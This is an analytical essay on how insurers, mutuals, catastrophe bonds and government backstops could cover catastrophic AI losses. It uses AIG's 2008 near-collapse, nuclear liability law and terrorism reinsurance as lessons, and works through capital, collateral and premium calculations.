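No rule could enable private insurers to pay for a disaster that costs trillions of dollars. But an insurer can make sure beforehand that it will have the money for losses of a few billion, or perhaps a few tens of billions, and a supervisor can check. AIG never did this for its swaps, and no supervisor required it to. Every safeguard has a drawback, usually that cover becomes more expensive or harder to buy.

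### Enough capital for the worst single event

AIG examined its large swaps one by one, although a fall in house prices could hit all 125 of the dangerous ones at once. An insurer of AI losses should instead hold capital against the most that one plausible event could make it pay. Suppose it has sold 5,000 policies with a limit of $2 million each. A rule that treats policies separately might require capital of 4 percent of each limit, or $400 million in total. But if 2,000 customers use the same company's AI models, and a fault in those models leads 1,000 of these customers to claim in full, the insurer owes $2 billion.

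Capital on that scale is expensive, because shareholders expect a higher return than the insurer can earn on safe bonds. If the gap is 8 percentage points, 2 billion dollars of capital costs 160 million a year, or 32,000 dollars per policy. The premium must also cover claims and expenses. The insurer can reduce the cost by limiting how many of its customers depend on one model provider:

| Share of customers using the largest provider | Loss if half of them claim in full | Yearly cost of capital per policy |
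|---|---:|---:|
| 10% | $0.5 billion | $8,000 |
| 20% | $1 billion | $16,000 |
| 40% | $2 billion | $32,000 |
| 80% | $4 billion | $64,000 |

A similar limit on American property would have held back AIGFP's mortgage business, whatever its model showed for each deal. An AI insurer with such a limit would have to turn customers away. Three providers supply the models behind more than 80 percent of AI deployments. If the insurer let at most 20 percent of its customers rely on each of these providers, it would have to find the other 40 percent among the less than 20 percent of deployments that use other models.

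The insurer could instead limit what it pays each customer when a provider fails. A limit of 500,000 dollars per policy would reduce the 2-billion-dollar loss to 500 million. Leung and colleagues expect insurers to adopt such limits, or to exclude provider failures altogether, well before anyone builds a larger solution. Trout and colleagues recommend exclusion for now. Exclusion would protect the insurer very well, but it would leave customers without cover for the event they can do least about, and developers' contracts usually let customers recover little from the developer.

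Neither kind of limit helps if a court ruling or a technical flaw affects the users of every model. The insurer therefore needs enough capital to cover at least one event that causes losses for all its AI customers at once.

### What a supervisor should count and test

In 2007 no American supervisor could see the combined risk of AIG's swaps and its mortgage investments. To avoid a repeat, supervisors would need regular reports of insurers' total AI exposure. Trout and colleagues suggest that American regulators and the governing council of Lloyd's collect data on the number of AI policies, the premiums and the loss ratios, which compare claims with premiums. They also want the council to track exposure across the Lloyd's market.

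The second suggestion matters more because premiums and loss ratios would have made AIGFP look excellent in 2006, when its mortgage swaps earned fees and had produced no claims. A supervisor needs total policy limits, broken down by model provider and by reinsurer. Insurers would have to ask customers which models they use, and ask again when customers switch.

Such totals would still omit silent cover. CSIS proposes a deadline by which insurers must declare, for each line of business, whether they cover AI losses, exclude them or leave it open. Some insurers would respond by adding exclusions, as they did when Lloyd's demanded similar declarations about cyberattacks, but their customers would at least learn before a loss that they had no cover.

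Supervisors would then have to decide which disasters to test. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) reviewed how insurers priced four kinds of catastrophe and found that they did fairly well with dangers they had thought about, even with little data. Life insurers had modelled pandemics and came through COVID-19 reasonably well. Property insurers lost heavily on business interruption policies because they had not foreseen long lockdowns and some wrongly believed their policies excluded pandemics. Testing a scenario can therefore be useful even if nobody trusts the probability assigned to it.

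AIG ran stress tests every quarter, but only to check whether the CDOs would default. A test for AI cover should also assess when each payment would fall due, which reinsurers might fail and what the insurer's investments would then be worth. The supervisor should choose the scenarios, since an insurer that chooses its own has a reason to pick mild ones.

The amount of capital would still depend heavily on guesses. Trout lists estimates of a catastrophic cyberattack that range from about $20 billion to more than $1 trillion, though some count insured losses and others count five years of lost economic output. In his most encouraging example, a 1981 study inferred from premiums that insurers expected serious damage to a nuclear reactor's core about once in 400 years of operation. A government report had estimated once in 20,000 years, and a 1992 review of actual accidents found that the insurers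 were closer to the truth.

That record suggests that insurers can price a rare disaster, but it doesn't transfer easily to AI. Insurers can inspect a reactor that will change little over decades, whereas AI developers replace their models within months. Premiums also include a margin for uncertainty, so the insurers may have thought accidents were less likely than their prices implied.

Better records of smaller failures would help. CSIS recommends a national database modelled on the American system for reporting aviation near misses, which removes names from reports and gives the people who file them some protection from penalties. Pilots and air traffic controllers submit tens of thousands of reports a year. Companies have the most reason to hide severe AI incidents, and CSIS would make reporting them compulsory in health care and critical infrastructure.

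### No early demands for cash

AIG's most dangerous contracts let buyers demand more collateral when AIG's credit rating fell. A supervisor could forbid an insurer of catastrophic AI losses from accepting such terms. Otherwise, a downgrade could turn claims payable over several years into an immediate demand for cash. The ban should also cover any reinsurance the insurer sells, because other insurers can bargain for such terms more easily than a small business can.

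Buyers would lose some protection, and they might pay less for the cover or insist that the insurer hold more capital. To protect them, the insurer could place collateral in a trust when the policy begins, in an amount that does not depend on its credit rating. This ties up money even in years without claims, but it prevents a sudden demand for collateral in a crisis.

The money backing the cover should also keep its value when AI companies are in trouble. An insurer could hold it in short-term government bonds and avoid the shares and debts of AI developers, chip makers and data-centre owners. If this reduced the return on 2 billion dollars by 2 percentage points, it would cost 40 million dollars a year. AIG's life insurers invested much of their cash from securities lending in mortgage-backed securities, which lost value in the same housing slump that caused AIG's losses on credit default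 swaps.

Trout and colleagues warn that no insurer can fully insulate itself from a collapse in AI investment, because the damage would spread through the economy. An insurer can at least avoid relying on backers that are exposed to the same industry it insures. For example, a parent company that has lent heavily to data centres is a poor source of emergency capital.

### A plan for closing the insurer

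Officials had only a weekend to deal with AIG, so an insurer of catastrophic AI losses should have a plan for closing before it sells its first policy. It should be a separate company with its own capital, and it should not guarantee the debts of other companies in its group, because AIG's guarantee of AIGFP showed how dangerous that can be. The drawback of separation is that the group cannot use the AI insurer's spare capital elsewhere.

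The plan would also have to settle who gets paid first. If the insurer has 2 billion dollars and owes about 3 billion, it can pay everyone about 67 cents on the dollar. If it pays early claims in full, much less will be left for later ones, so every customer has a reason to hurry. The insurer could instead pay everyone 50 cents on the dollar at first and the rest of their share once it knows the total owed. Victims would wait longer for part of their money, but none would gain by rushing to claim.

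Someone must handle an insurer's claims for years after it stops selling policies, so the insurer needs to set aside money for staff, lawyers and records. Customers also need replacement cover quickly if their loans or contracts require insurance. A wind-down plan could name insurers that have agreed to offer this cover, though they might refuse after a disaster unless the state shared the risk.

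### What it costs to hold all the money in advance

An insurer can pay a claim in full if it has already set aside the most it could owe. Suppose investors put up $10 billion to cover an AI disaster, with a 1 percent chance each year of losing all of it. The expected loss is $100 million a year. If investors also want 6 percent of their capital each year for taking the risk, they charge another $600 million. The annual premium is then $700 million, seven times the expected loss.

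Ordinary insurance is cheaper because the same capital backs many policies. Suppose an insurer covers ten unrelated disasters of 10 billion dollars each, all with a 1 percent yearly chance, and holds 20 billion in capital. It runs short only if three or more happen in one year, which should occur about once in 8,800 years. At the same six percentage points, the capital costs 1.2 billion a year, or 120 million per policy. Adding the expected loss of 100 million gives a premium of 220 million, less than a third of the fully funded price. But if several of the disasters turn out to have a common cause, this calculation is wrong, as AIG's was.

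A catastrophe bond fully funds the coverage of a single risk. Investors pay into a separate company, which keeps their money in safe securities and pays them interest and a share of the premium. If the disaster defined in the contract happens, the company pays out some or all of their money. Otherwise it returns the money when the bond ends. Investors can sell their bonds but cannot withdraw their money early.

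Such a company cannot fail as AIG nearly did, since it never owes more than it has collected and a downgrade doesn't increase what it owes. It still has to keep the money safe. In 2008 four catastrophe bonds got into trouble because their collateral had lost value and Lehman Brothers, which had promised to make up the difference, was bankrupt.

AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes that AI developers issue catastrophe bonds. It assumes an expected loss of 2 percent a year and estimates that investors would charge 10 to 14 percent of the cover each year. If five developers each paid about 10 million dollars a year, together they could buy 350 to 500 million dollars of cover. At the same prices, 10 billion dollars of cover would cost 1 to 1.4 billion dollars a year.

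Investors in catastrophe bonds for AI risk have a particular reason to charge a lot, because an AI disaster would probably also hurt the shares they already own, whereas a hurricane rarely moves the stock market. AI Frontiers suggests that they could protect themselves by also betting against technology shares. It adds that developers would pay less if independent assessors judged them safer, and that if the bonds didn't sell, that would be a sign that investors thought the danger was high. Trout and colleagues are more doubtful about how informative the prices would be, because developers know far more about their systems than investors do. Even in the older market for cyber insurance, catastrophe bonds supply only about 0.5 percent of cover.

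The larger obstacle is deciding when the bond pays. AI Frontiers describes three possible triggers:

| Trigger | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A court awards damages | The payment matches a proven loss | The case may take years |
| A measurable event occurs, such as a technical failure | The payment is fast | The event may not match the damage |
| AI losses across the industry pass a set total | Nobody has to prove which developer was at fault | A careful developer gains less from being careful |

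Leung and colleagues say that investors have no accepted measurement for AI, because an outage or the withdrawal of a model may have little to do with insured losses. An outage bond would pay nothing if a model gave harmful medical advice for a month without an outage. A 12-hour outage that did little harm might still trigger the bond. AI Frontiers suggests moving the money into escrow when a technical failure occurs and releasing it once a court confirms liability. That would secure the money quickly, but victims would still have to wait for the court.

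### Mutuals and captives

A mutual can charge its members after a disaster, but some may then be unable to pay. Members could reduce this wrong-way risk by paying part of the money early. Suppose each of five AI developers contributes 300 million dollars a year and promises another 1 billion after a loss. After five years without a loss, the mutual has 7.5 billion in cash. If two members are then bankrupt, the other three can still add 3 billion, for a total of 10.5 billion. With the same two bankruptcies in the first year, the mutual would have only 4.5 billion to pay claims, so it would need catastrophe bonds or other cover while it built up its fund.

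Trout favours mutuals mainly because they tend to prevent more losses than insurers owned by outside investors. Members understand one another's work and pay for one another's mistakes. Engineers from AI developers could spend time at the mutual, as happens in the nuclear industry. His examples are fairly persuasive about incentives, but they do not show that a handful of competing AI companies could stay solvent in a crisis that hit them all at once.

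A captive has no other members to call on, so any loss it has not reinsured stays with its parent. CSIS calls a captive "a balance sheet partition". It can still help victims if it keeps the money out of the parent's reach, but it helps very little if it lends the money back to the parent.

Leung and colleagues expect captives and mutuals to appear before reinsurance pools, catastrophe bonds or a state backstop, because companies can set up captives and mutuals without an agreed definition of an AI catastrophe. If so, the first large insurers of AI risk may be those that depend most on AI companies for their money.

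### How the state shares nuclear and terrorism losses

When the United States opened nuclear power to private companies, utilities largely refused to build plants without affordable insurance, and insurers would not sell it. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 divided the risk into layers, which Trout and colleagues describe as about 500 million dollars from ordinary insurers, about 13 billion from the nuclear industry, and the government above that. The operators pay the second layer only after an accident, whichever of them had it. For three sizes of accident, the division would be roughly:

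| Total damage | Insurers pay | Nuclear industry pays | Left for the state or the victims |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| $300 million | $0.3 billion | 0 | 0 |
| $5 billion | $0.5 billion | $4.5 billion | 0 |
| $20 billion | $0.5 billion | $13 billion | $6.5 billion |

The Act limits the industry's liability to roughly the first two layers. As a government backstop for larger losses, it commits Congress to consider further compensation but doesn't guarantee an amount.

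The second layer is the most attractive part for AI because it gives every company a reason to worry about its competitors' safety. But the nuclear industry has roughly a hundred reactors, so a $13 billion accident costs about $130 million per reactor. Five AI developers sharing that sum would owe $2.6 billion each, perhaps when investors were least willing to lend to them.

The Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002 commits the US government to share insurers' losses from attacks that the Treasury secretary certifies. Under terms that applied from 2020, each insurer pays losses up to 20 percent of its previous year's premiums in the relevant lines, and the government pays 80 percent of the rest, up to an overall limit. An insurer with $1 billion of such premiums and $5 billion of claims would pay the first $200 million and a fifth of the other $4.8 billion, or $1.16 billion altogether. The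 government would pay the remaining $3.84 billion. It charges insurers nothing in advance, but it can recover some of its money later through surcharges on policyholders.

Free protection of this kind can cause moral hazard, in which people take less care because someone else will bear the loss. Trout and colleagues call the programme "a straight subsidy" and cite evidence that it has caused moral hazard, but don't say how much. They prefer the nuclear arrangement, which has earned the government a modest net income. That income is only partly reassuring, because the United States has never had an accident large enough to test the upper layers.

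Evidence from pollution insurance suggests that private insurance doesn't have to make companies careless about disasters. In studies Trout reports, insurance for frequent, minor pollution sometimes led to more harm, while insurance for catastrophic pollution, such as leaks from storage tanks, seems to have reduced it. An insurer facing a huge claim has good reason to inspect its customer, but a state fund that charges every company the same fee gives nobody that reason.

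A government backstop for AI losses has an expected cost even if many years pass without a payment. If the state covers a 90 billion dollar loss that has a one in 500 chance of happening each year, the expected cost is 180 million dollars a year. CSIS, which wants Congress to prepare a layered backstop now but authorise it only once better data exist, underestimates this cost when it argues that a backstop the market never needed would cost nothing. AIG's swaps also seemed to cost nothing for several years. A government that charges for its guarantee at least avoids subsidising insurers and developers by the expected cost. It could also require better security in exchange, or give insurers summary results from its classified tests of AI models, as Trout and colleagues suggest.

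The law would need a clear definition of an AI catastrophe. CSIS points out that everyone knows where nuclear reactors are, while businesses in every sector build AI models into their work. It wants the law to specify the kind of model failure, the minimum total loss and the official who decides whether an event qualifies. As a warning, it cites the drug company Merck's dispute with its insurers over whether a war exclusion applied to the NotPetya cyberattack. The dispute involved about $1.4 billion and was settled in January 2024, more than six years after the attack.

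### Should AI developers have to buy insurance?

Yoshua Bengio, a prominent AI researcher, has called on governments to require AI companies to carry liability insurance, as nuclear operators must. Economists have long worried about "judgment-proof" companies, which could cause more damage than they could pay for. A developer worth $50 billion would lose no more from a $500 billion disaster than from a $50 billion one, so it has too little reason to prevent the larger one. Compulsory insurance would make the developer pay something in advance for the risk of the larger disaster.

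Cristian Trout had drawn lessons for AI from nuclear liability in a 2024 workshop paper. His 2025 article compares two versions of a mandate:

| | Version he rejects | Version he prefers |
|---|---|---|
| Who must buy | Many developers and businesses that use AI | A few developers of the most advanced models |
| What the policy covers | Many harms, most of them small | Named catastrophes, including failures of critical infrastructure |
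| Policy limit | About $100 million | $2 billion or more |
| Who may sell it | Almost any insurer, including captives | Highly rated insurers, but no captive that insures only its parent |

Trout expects the first version to change little, because insurers would sell small policies and wait for claims before studying the risk closely, and the largest developers would use their captive insurers. He expects the second version to force someone to study catastrophic risks before a catastrophe happened. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which could gain from a mandate, though he says other organisations funded the research.

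His own figures show why insurers might not be able to supply the cover. Insurers told him that they might sell policies of a few hundred million dollars for an annual premium of 6 to 10 percent of the limit, whereas cyber insurance typically costs 0.05 to 0.5 percent. He expects the market to fail much beyond 500 million dollars. He proposes encouraging developers to form a mutual and threatening them with a joint underwriting association, a pool that the state can force insurers to join, if they don't.

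Critics can reasonably object that this would push insurers into a risk they cannot cover. If five developers each had a 2-billion-dollar policy with the same specialised insurer, a flaw common to their models could cost it 10 billion dollars at once. Trout wants one mutual insurer to dominate because it would invest more in safety, but that would also concentrate the losses. A compulsory pool would be less motivated to prevent a disaster but better able to pay for one, because it would spread the 10 billion dollars over the whole insurance industry, which could absorb it.

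His requirement of a high credit rating also has a drawback. If the insurer lost its rating after a disaster, developers would have to look for cover elsewhere, and the insurer would lose their premiums. This would be much milder than a collateral call, since the developers could not demand 2 billion dollars in cash. But regulators would need to give the insurer time to recover, or the rule could cause it to fail when it might have survived.

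A mandate to buy insurance can also subsidize developers if the state caps their liability in exchange, as it did for nuclear operators, or charges too little to reinsure the policies. A compulsory pool could do the same if regulators held its premiums down, because insurers would try to recover the loss from their other customers. Trout thinks a high enough cap would do little harm, since companies probably stop adding precautions once the possible damage exceeds some level. He offers no measurement of that level for AI developers.

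According to Trout and colleagues, the law professor Gabriel Weil would put more of the burden on developers by having courts award larger punitive damages after a near miss. Suppose a developer's carelessness caused $5 million of damage but had a one-in-1,000 chance of causing $100 billion. The expected catastrophic loss was $100 million, and a court could add roughly that amount to the award. The developer would then pay for the risk while it could still afford to. Other scholars would restrict punitive damages to make the risk easier to insure, which conflicts with Weil's aim of making developers pay for it.

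All these proposals assume that someone can tell a careful developer from a careless one. Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff doubt that insurers can make this distinction. In their study of cyber insurance, they found that insurers had competed on price and had done little to improve their customers' security. Trout replies that a mandate could still discourage reckless growth if insurers based premiums on simple facts, such as the size of a developer's operations. He adds that insurers can refuse to cover a company that lacks basic protections. The legal scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey think the fears about insuring AI are exaggerated and that a market will develop as it did for cyberattacks.

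CSIS proposes that governments license independent organisations to check AI systems. Fathom, the non-profit that developed this idea, paid for the CSIS paper. Weil objects that developers would choose and pay their own checkers, as banks chose the rating agencies that approved their mortgage securities. He prefers scrutiny by companies with their own capital at risk. CSIS replies that the state would license the checkers and bar their staff from owning shares in the companies they check. Weil's comparison is a good one, but AIG had its own capital at risk and still trusted the ratings.

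In June 2026 members of Congress from both parties released a draft of the Great American AI Act, which would require large developers to hire a licensed checker within a year and repeat the check every six months. CSIS mentions no requirement to buy insurance in its account of the draft. By October some industry officials were calling for a federal liability backstop, according to Hindustan Times. David Sacks, a member of a new White House task force on AI, suggested that insurance could strengthen the industry's voluntary agreement on internal controls. If staff reported a safety problem under the agreement, an insurer might in some cases refuse to cover the executives' personal liability. Executives would then have a reason to fix problems, but also to discourage staff from reporting them.
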